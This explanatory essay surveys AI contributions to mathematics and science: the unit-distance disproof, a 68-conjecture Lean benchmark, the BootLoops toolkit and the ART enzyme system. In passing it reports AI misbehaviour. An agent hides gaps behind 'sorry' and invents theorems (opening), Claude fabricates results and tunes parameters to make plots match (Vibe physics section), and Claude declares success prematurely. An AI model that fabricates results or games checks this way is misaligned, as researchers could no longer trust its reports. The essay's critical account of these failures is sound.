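In its failed attempts, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a single "sorry", the placeholder Lean allows for a missing proof. It also filled gaps with nonexistent theorems that it attributed to the literature. A human reader might have believed these theorems, but Lean does not accept a proof with gaps.

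Tsoukalas and colleagues report a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem, but only nine of their 353 attempts succeeded. At $300 per attempt, each solution would have cost nearly $12,000. *h1* (2026), which reran some of the solved problems with another system, warns that its own cost figures count only successful searches.

### A question about distances, answered with number theory

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946. Nine mathematicians, including Alon and Bloom, confirmed the proof and published a simpler version in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (2026). A later project translated the result into Lean.

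The problem is to find the maximum number of pairs among n points on a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős used a square grid. In a large grid with a spacing of 1, a point in the middle has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 5² equals both 3² + 4² and 5² + 0². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size makes those distances 1. Larger grids contain distances that occur in more directions, and Erdős used them to show that the maximum number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^(1 + c/log log n), where c is a constant.

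The extra exponent, c/log log n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that for any fixed ε above zero, the number of pairs in any arrangement stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. The model found arrangements that exceed this limit for one fixed ε and arbitrarily large n.

It did so with algebraic number theory, the study of number systems that extend the ordinary fractions. A grid point (a, b) can stand for the complex number a + bi, where i² = −1. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has size 1. Prime numbers can be used to find numbers of size 1. In this system 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has size 1. The prime 13 similarly gives (5 + 12i)/13. Multiplying such numbers gives more numbers of size 1.

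Erdős's grid in effect brings in more and more primes while keeping the same number system. The new construction keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system:

1. Choose a system whose numbers have 2f coordinates instead of two. In a suitable system, a prime such as 101 breaks into f pairs of factors. Each pair offers a separate choice, so the supply of numbers of size 1 can grow exponentially with f.
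2. Make sure that other effects do not cancel this gain. Larger systems usually have more thinly spread numbers and less orderly factorisation. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found a way to build an endless sequence of systems in which these losses stay under control.
3. Treat the numbers in such a system as a regular lattice in a space with 2f dimensions. Take the points inside a bounded region and keep one complex coordinate of each, which places them on a plane. Pairs that differ by a number of size 1 are now one unit apart.

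Suppose this produces n = Pᶠ points, with an average of Gᶠ others at distance 1 from each, where P and G stay fixed as f grows and G is greater than 1. The number of pairs at distance 1 is then nGᶠ/2, or half of n^(1 + log G/log P). The extra exponent, log G/log P, no longer shrinks as n grows, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

The model's proof needed several primes, and Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians, simplified it to use only one. The extra exponent in the simplified proof is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reports that Sawin then raised it to 0.014114. That is still small, since a million to the power 0.014 is about 1.2, but the conjecture was about how fast the number of pairs grows.

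### What the mathematicians thought was new

Most parts of the construction already existed. Mathematicians had built such sequences of number systems, with primes that split in all of them, and had used the resulting lattices to design codes and to pack spheres in many dimensions. The method of producing numbers of size 1 resembles one that Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used for another purpose. According to Alon and colleagues, the new step was to let the number of coordinates grow without limit. Bloom calls the construction a natural but "highly non-trivial" generalisation of Erdős's grid.

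This is synthesis in a strong sense, because the model had to choose the second field itself and then make that field's tools work. It is also cross-domain, although Erdős's grid already depended on number theory, so the model had a connection to follow.

Bloom thinks people missed the result because it required several unlikely things at once. A mathematician had to spend a long time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, expect other number systems to help, and know the relevant theory well. Sawin explains that mathematicians were unlikely to expect help from other number systems because any single larger system gives the same bound as Erdős's grid, so someone who tried one would see no reason to continue. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using number systems with a limited number of coordinates, and had given up.

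Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the right group of experts would have found the counterexample if they had put in as much time as they later spent studying the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble such a group. Forecasters make a similar argument for AI, that one model can hold the knowledge of specialists who would never have met. The model also had advantages besides knowledge. Arul Shankar, who read its chain of thought, noted that it spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample. Timothy Gowers adds that the risk of wasting time deters a model much less than it deters people.

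Noga Alon, a leading combinatorialist who had heard Erdős lecture on the problem, called the solution an outstanding achievement. Gowers said he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". But he was relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea. Bloom asked whether the result had improved anyone's understanding of geometry and answered with a "moderated yes". The result showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, but it introduced no new geometric tools.

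The result has already been useful elsewhere. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers.

Wood criticized the model's paper for not properly citing earlier work with closely related ideas, although the model was in some sense familiar with all of it. Wood also cautioned that one success doesn't show how often AI has wrongly claimed a proof. OpenAI chose the problem and ran the model, and Epoch AI says that AI companies have disclosed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results.

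### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

In August 2026 OpenAI announced ten more results, including solutions to three more of Erdős's problems. Bloom had criticised using his website to test AI, because many of the problems AI had solved were obscure and could be solved with standard methods. He and Adamczewski made a better test by choosing the problems in advance. Bloom picked 68 open conjectures, each important enough that a person who solved it could publish in a leading journal.

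Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean. The models had no internet access but could search a collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, the model that later studied the 1808 sketchbook, solved two conjectures. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

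At $300 an attempt, two successes in 68 work out at about $10,000 each. Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and its total rose to five:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
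| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra solved two of the problems every time, while all 172 attempts at 56 others failed. Repeating an attempt therefore helps with some problems, but Astra could not solve most of the problems on the list.

Problem 1, one of the successes, is about sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different total. One example is {1, 2, 4, 8}. Another is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of n numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. He dated the question to 1931, when he was 18, and called it perhaps his first serious problem. The best earlier construction had brought the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that for large enough sets it can fall below any fixed fraction of 2ⁿ.

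These results are impressive as mathematics, but they are weaker evidence that AI can join distant fields. Astra's disproof of problem 1 uses linear algebra, which every mathematician learns, and its arguments for problems 74 and 126 are elementary. Astra also found a short proof for problem 548, a 1962 conjecture about which networks must contain every tree of a given size, by counting orderings of the points in a network. Problem 571 is the only unclear case, because nobody has yet worked out how its long proof relates to earlier research. Bloom wrote informal summaries of all five and describes them as placeholders until experts have studied the proofs properly.

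It is also unclear whether the library of papers helped. In an earlier test on other conjectures, models did no better with the library than without it. They may have learned most of what they needed in training, or the hard part may be finding an argument rather than a reference.

The score could also underestimate Astra. A model may find a proof but fail to write it in Lean, especially if the proof relies on theorems that are not yet in Lean's library. OpenAI's unit-distance proof was 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. A model that found the same proof in this test would probably have run out of money before submitting it.

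First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from contributors' own research that they have solved but never posted online. Referees read the answers. In the second round, four AI systems attempted ten problems, and seven of the problems received at least one answer that was correct or needed only minor changes. Success rates in mathematics depend heavily on who picks the problems. First Proof's contributors chose problems with short proofs, while Bloom chose ones that had gone unsolved for decades.

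### More proofs than readers

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) expects checking proofs to become the bottleneck. Sites such as Bloom's already contain dozens of AI-generated proofs, and no expert has volunteered to check a substantial number of them. Some of the people who submitted them have said they aren't qualified to check them. Tao also worries about proofs that Lean accepts but nobody understands, because mathematicians can't easily build on them.

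First Proof used 30 referees for 39 answers, with two or three reading each answer. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. At the same ratio, reviewing them would take about 550 referees.

Lean can do part of this work once someone has written a proof in it and confirmed that the formal statement is the right one. But First Proof's referees also judged whether an answer was new and cited earlier work accurately, which Lean can't do. Lean could have confirmed every step of a correct proof for problem 333, the one Barreto posted at Christmas, without revealing that Erdős had settled the question 48 years before.

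## BootLoops: carrying methods from one field to another

Most of the tools in Astra's proofs would be familiar to any mathematician. Matthew Schwartz, a particle physicist at Harvard, has tried to use a model to carry tools to fields where few specialists know them. In the summer of 2026 he and Anthropic's Claude built BootLoops, a collection of programs for exact calculations in physics. He then had Claude look for problems in other sciences that the same programs could solve. Zinner (2026), in *The Grind Makes the Scientist*, reports that this led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months.

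Schwartz is a visiting researcher at Anthropic. The company funded BootLoops, though it does not run the project or endorse the results.

### Choosing problems to suit the model

Schwartz (2026), in *Vibe physics*, describes an earlier experiment in which he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a whole calculation in theoretical physics, using only text prompts and never touching a file himself. The resulting paper took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. Schwartz writes that Claude was fast but "sloppy enough that I found domain expertise essential". Because he knew the physics, he caught that Claude had made up some results and had adjusted parameters to make plots match when it should have looked for the error.

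In *Claude-shaped science*, a guest post published on Anthropic's website on 1 October, Schwartz (2026) says he then stopped treating Claude as a graduate student and looked for "Claude-shaped" problems instead. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* describes these as problems that draw on Claude's broad knowledge, its coding and mathematics, and its ability to read papers and data at machine speed.

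In one early task, Schwartz asked Claude to combine methods from several of his papers and from related research. Some existed as code in four programming languages, and others only as descriptions in papers. According to Zinner, Claude took about 20 minutes to reproduce the results of one of Schwartz's papers, whereas Schwartz had spent weeks writing code to do it. Claude also told him that his method was inefficient and that there was a better algorithm, which he had not known about. If that algorithm had already been published, Claude was retrieving it rather than inventing it, but it had found something a specialist in the field had missed.

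### The programs and the model

BootLoops consists of ordinary programs and a set of instructions that tell a language model what each program does, when to use it and how to test its output. The model runs as an agent that plans a calculation, runs the programs and reads the results. If the toolkit lacks an operation, the model writes a new program, tests it on cases with known answers and adds it to the toolkit. The physics calculations alone required about a hundred new programs.

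The model's weights stay the same throughout. What it works out on one problem remains as code and documentation, which a later model can also use. This partly answers Gwern's complaint that a released model is like a person who cannot form new memories.

Schwartz (2026), in *BootLoops*, says that the programs compute every number and that no result depends on the model's judgment. The first claim is important because language models often make mistakes in long calculations. The second is too strong. The model wrote the programs, apart from modified copies of public software, and it decides how to express a scientific question in a form they accept. If it chooses the wrong formula, a program can evaluate that formula correctly and still give a wrong answer. Schwartz acknowledges that a bug could make a program skip cases it was supposed to cover, and he recommends planting known answers among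 the cases to see whether the program finds them.

The strongest test of the BootLoops toolkit is in physics, where it has produced exact formulas for 30 difficult integrals. Fifteen matched formulas already in the literature, and Schwartz found no earlier calculation of the other 15. He accepted a formula only if it matched a separate numerical calculation to at least 30 digits, at points not used to find the formula. That makes a lucky match essentially impossible. Both calculations could still be wrong if they started from the same mistaken description of the problem, so a separate program checks for that.

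Schwartz claims that BootLoops is new in bringing methods from different fields together as working programs, operated by a model that knows all of those fields. He says that none of the individual methods is new.

### From particle collisions to family trees

Physicists calculate what happens when particles collide by adding up contributions from Feynman diagrams, which depict the ways the particles could interact. Particles in a closed loop of a diagram can have any momentum, so the calculation has to integrate over all the possibilities. After a standard change of variables, the integral looks like this:

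∫ P₁(x)^a₁ · P₂(x)^a₂ ⋯ dx

Here x stands for several variables. The diagram determines the polynomials P₁, P₂ and so on, and their exponents.

Statisticians use integrals of the same form to compare hypotheses. The *evidence* for a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data, averaged over all possible values of its unknown quantities. Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten. A fair coin produces that exact sequence with probability 1/1,024. A coin that lands heads with probability x produces it with probability x⁸(1 − x)², which averages 1/495 over all values of x from 0 to 1. The data are therefore about twice as probable under an unknown bias as under a fair coin, which is only weak support for the unknown bias. The expression x⁸(1 − x)² is again a product of polynomials raised to powers, with the numbers of heads and tails as the powers.

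Biologists face a larger version of this problem when they use DNA to work out how species are related. Four species can be joined in three different trees, each with five branches, if one ignores the position of the common ancestor. In the simplest model of mutation, a DNA base at one end of a branch is the same at the other end with probability (1 + 3x)/4, and has changed to each of the other three bases with probability (1 − x)/4. Here x = e^(−4t/3), where t is the branch's length in expected changes per site.

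The probability of any pattern of bases across the four species is then a polynomial in five variables, one for each branch. If 200 sites show a certain pattern, the polynomial for that pattern has an exponent of 200. The evidence for a tree is therefore the same kind of integral as the one for a Feynman diagram:

| | Feynman diagram | Evolutionary tree |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | one for each internal line | one for each branch |
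| Polynomials | determined by the diagram | determined by the tree |
| Exponents | depend on the powers of the internal lines | numbers of sites with each pattern |
| Result | a contribution to the collision | the evidence for the tree |

A single branch shows why the answer can be exact. If the base stays the same at one site and changes to a particular other base at a second site, the joint probability is (1 + 3x)(1 − x)/16, or (1 + 2x − 3x²)/16. When every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the average of this probability is exactly 1/16.

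The calculation becomes much harder with more data. For 1,000 sites and five branches, the multiplied-out polynomial could have about a million billion terms. Particle physicists facing a similar difficulty had already found that integrals whose exponents differ by whole numbers obey fixed relations, so a small number of them determine all the others. The coin is the simplest example. Going from eight heads in ten tosses to nine in eleven multiplies the evidence by 9/12, which turns 1/495 into 1/660 without a new integral. BootLoops finds the corresponding relations for trees using Annihilator, a program that Schwartz and Claude had built for Feynman integrals and reused unchanged.

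### What an exact answer adds

For 30 years biologists have estimated the evidence for evolutionary trees by random sampling, which leaves some uncertainty. BootLoops instead gives it as a ratio of two whole numbers. UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints*, summarising an article in Science News, reports that two of the possible trees for humans, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans have exactly the same probability. The result comes from a manuscript written with the evolutionary biologist Scott Edwards.

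No amount of sampling could have proved the tie exact, because sampling would only give two similar numbers. But proving an exact tie may not require BootLoops either. Schwartz explains that two trees tie if swapping the species' labels turns one tree into the other and leaves all the pattern counts unchanged. Anyone who noticed that symmetry in the counts could predict the tie without calculating an integral.

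A tie between two of the three trees also doesn't cast doubt on the usual family tree, because the third can still have far more support than either. Much larger genetic comparisons show that chimpanzees are our closest living relatives.

Exactness would matter more if sampling often led biologists to choose the wrong tree. If one tree is a thousand times as probable as another, an estimate off by 10% leads to the same conclusion. The exact method also works only for trees of four or five species with simple models of mutation. For more complicated models, the programs can sometimes calculate guaranteed upper and lower limits, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of species. Ten species have more than two million possible trees. The most practical use of the exact answers may be to test the sampling programs that biologists will still need for larger problems.

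The answer is also exact only under its assumptions. Making every value of x equally likely implies an average branch length of 0.75 changes per site, whereas human and chimpanzee DNA differs at only a little over 1% of comparable sites. A prior that favours shorter branches can fix this. It multiplies the integrand by a power of x and can still give an exact fraction, but a biologist has to notice that the convenient uniform prior is unrealistic.

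The connection between the two fields was already partly known. By 2009, statisticians had calculated integrals of this kind exactly for small models. In 2021 the mathematicians Bernd Sturmfels and Simon Telen published a paper relating particle collisions to likelihoods in statistics. Schwartz cites other work by both of them. BootLoops turned a connection that some mathematicians knew about into software that a biologist could use. This is still cross-domain synthesis, since few people who build evolutionary trees read about Feynman integrals. The link here is a shared formula, whereas in Swanson's scheme a measurable substance or process linked the two literatures.

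### Medicare's star ratings

A second example involves much simpler mathematics and a great deal of money. Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, pays for private plans and rates them from one to five stars. It scores each plan on many measures of quality, and for most of these it chooses four cut points that divide the scores into five groups. A plan with a high enough overall rating receives a bonus.

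A good grouping puts similar scores together. To measure this, people usually square each score's distance from the average of its group and add up the squares. A smaller total means a better grouping.

One common shortcut starts with each score in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups that add least to this total. Suppose four plans score 0, 3, 5.9 and 9 and must be split into two groups. The shortcut first merges 3 and 5.9, the closest pair. Merging 0 into that group then adds least to the total, which leaves {0, 3, 5.9} and {9}, with a squared error of about 17.4. The best grouping is {0, 3} and {5.9, 9}, with an error of about 9.3. The shortcut can't find this grouping because it never separates scores it has merged.

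In 1958, Walter Fisher published a method for finding the best grouping. The best groups are always unbroken runs in the sorted list of scores, so the only question is where to cut the list. With 500 plans and five groups, there are about 2.5 billion ways to place the four cuts. Fisher's method avoids trying them all by finding the best way to divide the first few scores, then using those results to do the same for longer lists. This takes about half a million comparisons, which a laptop can do almost instantly.

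Medicare's procedure is more complicated than the example. BFI Consulting Group describes it as hierarchical clustering, the family of methods the shortcut belongs to. Wakely (2024), an actuarial firm, reports that since the 2024 ratings Medicare has removed extreme scores before clustering, which raised many of the cut points. Medicare then repeats the clustering ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the plans each time, and averages the resulting cut points. It also limits how far most cut points can move from one year to the next.

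These extra steps make the ratings more stable, but both they and the shortcut may cause a published cut point to differ from Fisher's optimum. Federal rules call for small differences within each star category, but they also specify hierarchical clustering. A plan that would have earned another star under Fisher's method therefore did not lose it through an arithmetic error, though the exact calculation is an argument for changing the rule.

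Using exact cut points would reportedly change 34 plan ratings, with between $0.9 billion and $1.4 billion at stake. That amount is plausible for so few ratings. In an example from BFI Consulting Group, a plan with 50,000 members receives an extra $33 million a year for reaching four stars, and 34 such bonuses would total about $1.1 billion. UA.News says taxpayers could have saved about $1 billion in 2025–2027. However, new cut points can raise some ratings and lower others, so the total change in payments could be larger than the savings.

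This case is a weaker example of synthesis than the evolutionary trees. Fisher's method is well known among statisticians, mapmakers use it to choose colour bands, and free software for it has existed for years. Someone only had to notice that it applied to Medicare. A smaller squared error also doesn't show that the stars describe the quality of care any better. A health economist would have to investigate that separately.

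### Rounding errors and a random walk

Several of the other projects replace ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 digits and discards the rest. The lost digits are usually harmless, but Schwartz gives a well-known example where they are not. Start with the numbers 2 and −4, and calculate each later number from the two before it:

next = 111 − 1130/(latest) + 3000/(latest × previous)

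The sequence approaches 6. When a computer calculates it using 16 digits, rounding errors grow about seventeenfold with each step, and the result approaches 100 with no sign of a problem in the output.

*Ball arithmetic* stores each number with a guaranteed limit on its error. On this sequence, the limit is at first too large to guarantee any digits, but the method gives the correct answer when the program raises the precision. Numerical analysts developed this kind of arithmetic in the 1960s. Schwartz wants to use it, along with exact fractions, to check published figures in other fields.

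One of these figures concerns whether a place in the United States meets the legal ozone limit of 70 parts per billion. The regulation truncates the final average instead of rounding it, so 70.9 counts as 70 and passes. Schwartz recalculates the results from public monitoring data to find out how much this matters. Checking the arithmetic could help regulators, but it requires hardly any knowledge from a distant field.

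Exact arithmetic is more clearly useful in population genetics. Researchers infer how harmful or helpful mutations are from how often they occur in a sample of people. When natural selection is strong and the sample is large, ordinary arithmetic fails. Schwartz and Michael Desai, who studies evolution at Harvard, calculated the expected frequencies exactly. Other researchers can use these values to find where their own programs become unreliable.

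Tools have also moved between fields other than physics. Ball arithmetic can produce limits that are correct but much too far apart. For example, if x is between 1 and 2, a simple program calculates that x − x is between −1 and 1, because it treats the two x's as unrelated. In a calculation about language, the same problem produced limits 10²² apart. Claude wrote a program that keeps track of such relationships, and Schwartz later used it for problems in statistics and population genetics.

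The most substantial mathematical result outside the physics integrals concerns a random walk in three dimensions. In 1939 George Watson found an exact formula for a walk that is equally likely to move along each of the three axes. Nobody knew whether a similar formula existed when the three probabilities are all different. BootLoops showed that there is no formula of the kind people were looking for. Such a formula would satisfy a differential equation of order four, but the simplest equation for the general walk has order five and cannot be broken into smaller ones. Schwartz is writing up the proof with the mathematician Noam Elkies and the physicist Thomas Grimm. Others can check its central identity by differentiation, without relying on Claude.

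Some of the 36 manuscripts rely more on Claude processing large amounts of material than on a method from another field. NDTV Profit mentions an automated check of the data and code behind 4,452 economics papers, and a database of word stress in 6,072 languages. According to UA.News, the database is more than eight times as large as any earlier one. It may be very useful to linguists, but compiling it is closer to absorption than to synthesis.

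### Correct results that specialists already expected

The ecology project successfully carried a method from one field to another. Stephen Hubbell proposed in his neutral theory that chance could explain the changing mix of tree species in a forest, without any species having an advantage. In 2005 Rampal Etienne published a formula for testing this against tree counts, but computing it exactly was too slow for large forests. Claude found the formula when Schwartz asked it to look for problems outside physics.

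The calculation, applied to tree counts from Barro Colorado Island in Panama, showed the mix of species changing 4.5 times as fast as neutral theory allows. Schwartz was excited and took the result to James O'Dwyer, an expert on the theory. As Zinner retells it, O'Dwyer was impressed by the calculation but said it would likely "be met with a shrug by many ecologists". They already knew that real forests change faster than the theory predicts, and the new result only gave a more precise estimate of the difference.

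O'Dwyer then suggested a better use for it. Ecologists could subtract what chance can explain and study the rest, which should reflect competition, natural selection and differences between species. He and Schwartz built a new model on this basis. Claude had found a formula and a way to calculate it, and Schwartz had supplied the tools, but neither had recognised the question that would interest an ecologist.

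The summary of Schwartz's guest post describes many of Claude's connections as "technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first". In almost every project outside physics, the work became interesting only after a specialist redirected it. The problem was different in the Stanford studies, where ideas that reviewers liked often failed in practice.

Claude also preferred old and heavily cited debates, as might be expected of a model trained on text, since famous debates appear in far more documents than recent ones. This is a serious drawback when the aim is to find overlooked connections, because specialists have usually thought hardest about the famous questions and may have moved on to others. UA.News notes that the preference could narrow the range of topics the system considers.

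According to NDTV Profit, Schwartz also reports that Claude declares success too early, misjudges how long tasks will take and continues with slow calculations when it could write a faster program. He advises researchers to look at the plots themselves and question the conclusions. He says he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to agree with them in fields he doesn't know. That is a problem because Claude can make up results that only an expert is likely to notice, as it did in the Vibe physics project.

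Schwartz describes the purpose of BootLoops as filling in the "convex hull" of the scientific literature, meaning everything that lies between the points already known, and does not claim that it extends knowledge far beyond what people already have. This is close to what Wolf calls manifold filling, but Wolf considers it a limitation and Schwartz considers it an enormous opportunity. The ecology project suggests that both have a point, because it filled a real gap but did not automatically tell ecologists anything they wanted to know.

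### How far anyone has checked the manuscripts

The 36 manuscripts came from about 400 candidate problems, and 19 coauthors contributed to them. About one candidate in eleven became a manuscript, but that success rate isn't comparable to Astra's two solutions to 68 conjectures, where Lean checked whether the proofs were correct. Schwartz and his colleagues chose which problems to write up, so a candidate could also drop out because it was dull or because they had no time for it.

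According to Schwartz, all 36 manuscripts were still being explored and verified in early October 2026. The BootLoops paper lists the project's website as the source for its companion papers and doesn't name a journal for any of them. The paper is dated 1 October, so outside specialists had had little chance to find errors. The lack of published corrections at that point is therefore very weak evidence of how many will eventually be needed.

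Anyone with the right software can confirm an integral to 30 digits or verify that a set of cut points has the smallest squared error, but it is much harder to judge whether a model of a forest leaves out something important or whether a change to Medicare's ratings would benefit patients. Exact calculation does not help with those judgments. UA.News reports that scientists consider extensive human oversight and expert evaluation necessary.

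Expert involvement also seems to vary. Specialists are coauthors of the papers on evolutionary trees, population genetics and gene activity. But the BootLoops paper's reference list gives Schwartz as the only author of the manuscripts on Medicare, ozone, clinical trials, the authorship of Shakespeare and the Bible, and the Voynich manuscript, a medieval book in an unknown script that nobody has convincingly read. He thanks a long list of people, so he may have had advice on these. But they are all outside his own field, and he says he tends to agree with Claude on such subjects, so they need independent review more than the coauthored papers do.

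## An enzyme system and a chemical reaction proposed by AI

The BootLoops results were calculations, so a computer could produce them from start to finish. Two other projects from autumn 2026 also needed laboratory experiments. In one, Anthropic's agents found an unfamiliar set of genes in viruses. In the other, Google DeepMind and the Polish start-up Molecule.one used AI to develop a chemical reaction.

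### A repeat beside an unusual enzyme

Anthropic formed a biology research group in spring 2026 and announced the group's first result on 23 September in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Six of the group's researchers give the details in a preprint, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage et al.). They were looking for new *reverse transcriptases*, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Bacteria often use these enzymes to defend themselves against phages, and the enzymes often work with a protein whose gene lies next to their own.

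The researchers used agents running Claude Mythos 5 to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives the preprint's figures. The search ran for 21.5 hours without human input and took 949 agent sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. They found about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. Many news reports round the 19 reports to 20, and some wrongly describe the roughly 3,500 candidates as enzymes.

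The main discovery came from a side investigation. According to the Czech article *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů a našel ve virech něco*, from SMARTmania, one agent sent another to check the DNA just in front of the genes that encode an unusual group of reverse transcriptases. The second agent loaded the DNA as plain text, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, and reported seeing a repeating pattern "by eye", although the researchers' instructions had not mentioned repeats. It then counted the repeats, measured the gaps between them, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report.

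The pattern resembles part of CRISPR, a system that bacteria use against viruses. A CRISPR array repeats a short DNA sequence many times, with a different stretch of about 30 letters between repeats. Many of these stretches are copies of DNA from viruses that attacked earlier. The cell copies the array into RNA and cuts the RNA into pieces. Each piece guides a protein such as Cas9 to matching DNA, which the protein cuts. Scientists can aim Cas9 at a gene of their choice by supplying a different guide, which is why CRISPR became a gene-editing tool.

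Anthropic named its system *array-associated reverse transcriptases*, or ART. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually long DNA, and has three parts: the enzyme, a neighbouring gene for a protein of unknown function, and an array with 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat. In CRISPR, each gap between repeats encodes a different guide. ART's gaps may work differently, because they are 120 to 220 letters long, several times longer than in CRISPR, and there are no *cas* genes nearby to make a protein like Cas9.

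ART looks at least as much like a retron, a bacterial system that biologists have known about since the 1980s. A retron also combines a reverse transcriptase with noncoding RNA and, usually, a partner protein. Bacteria use retrons to defend against phages, and researchers have adapted some for gene editing. The new feature in ART is the array, which could supply one enzyme with many different RNAs.

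### What the laboratory showed

Anthropic's scientists did all the laboratory work. They chose ART for testing, made cells copy the arrays into RNA and analysed the product, as the Czech site Centrum.cz describes. The arrays produced separate short RNAs, as CRISPR arrays do.

Further evidence came from a 2022 experiment by other researchers, in which a jumbo phage infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, the short RNAs made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA. This makes it unlikely that the array is useless DNA, but it doesn't show what the phage uses the RNAs for.

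Yoon and colleagues have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. The next experiments would test whether the purified enzyme makes DNA, whether it binds to the RNAs from the array, and what a phage can no longer do without the array. Dmitri Perrin, of Queensland University of Technology, notes in CHIP's *Autonomiczne odkrycie w genomie gigantycznych fagów* (2026) that the system resembles CRISPR in its layout, and that there is no evidence that the two systems do the same thing.

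Dario Amodei was more optimistic, writing on X that Anthropic suspected ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". At the United Nations the same day he called the finding preliminary, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. Anthropic argues that only a handful of known systems share ART's combination of features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a good reason to study ART, but a handful of examples is too few to predict what ART does, particularly when nobody has observed any activity from its enzyme.

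A discovery from Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT has stronger evidence behind it. According to the McGovern Institute, his team used a protein language model to sort the results of a large search. One group of proteins stood out because regularly spaced repeats lay beside its genes. The team found more than 20,000 of these proteins, mostly in phages, and showed that the repeats encode RNA guides. It also got the proteins to cut chosen DNA in human cells. Zhang read Anthropic's preprint before its release and called the arrays "genuinely intriguing".

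Japanese researchers published the first CRISPR repeats in 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, and it became a programmable cutting tool only in 2012. ART should take less time to figure out because biologists now have much better methods and know what to look for, but with an agent's report they are still roughly where CRISPR researchers were at the start.

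### Mestre's unpublished work

The enzyme was already known. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* cites a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that described a retron-type reverse transcriptase and a neighboring non-coding region in a jumbo phage called MarsHill. Anthropic acknowledges the earlier work on the enzyme but claims to be the first to recognize that the enzyme, the repeats and the partner gene belong together.

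A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had already recognised this too. According to his account in a New York Times report, reprinted as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he came across the enzymes in 2022, and in 2023 a company he had advised filed a patent that covered them and named him as a co-inventor. His group calls the systems "jumbotrons" and says it had known about the repeats for more than a year, though it had not published this.

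Mestre had also used Claude heavily in the work. He had given it drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons, and his group had shared its unpublished analysis of the same 2022 infection data that Anthropic's agents later used. He worried that Anthropic had trained its newer models on this material.

Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its biology team could not see them.

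The two accounts of who found ART first are compatible. The New York Times reviewed messages and figures documenting Mestre's research, and Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had been discussing these systems with Mestre for years. So some specialists already knew about ART, although Anthropic appears to have been the first to describe it publicly. In the phage case with Google's co-scientist, by contrast, the specialists had already published the pieces. Credit usually goes to whoever publishes first, on the assumption that they had not seen the other group's work.

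Whether Claude had seen it is harder to settle. Mestre accepts that coincidences happen, but finds it suspicious that the agents found such a rare system so quickly and then turned to the same dataset. Finding a rare system is fairly weak evidence, because an exhaustive search is supposed to find rare things. The choice of dataset is also weak evidence, because anyone checking whether the array was active would look for RNA measurements from infected cells, and there can't be many for jumbo phages. Amodei has also said that a Stanford team independently described a comparable but distinct system, which suggests that several groups were getting close to this kind of result.

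But Anthropic's denial is also hard for outsiders to check. In 2025 the company changed its consumer terms to let it train on chats from personal accounts unless users opted out. Its denial therefore depends on what this particular model was trained on, rather than on a general rule against such training.

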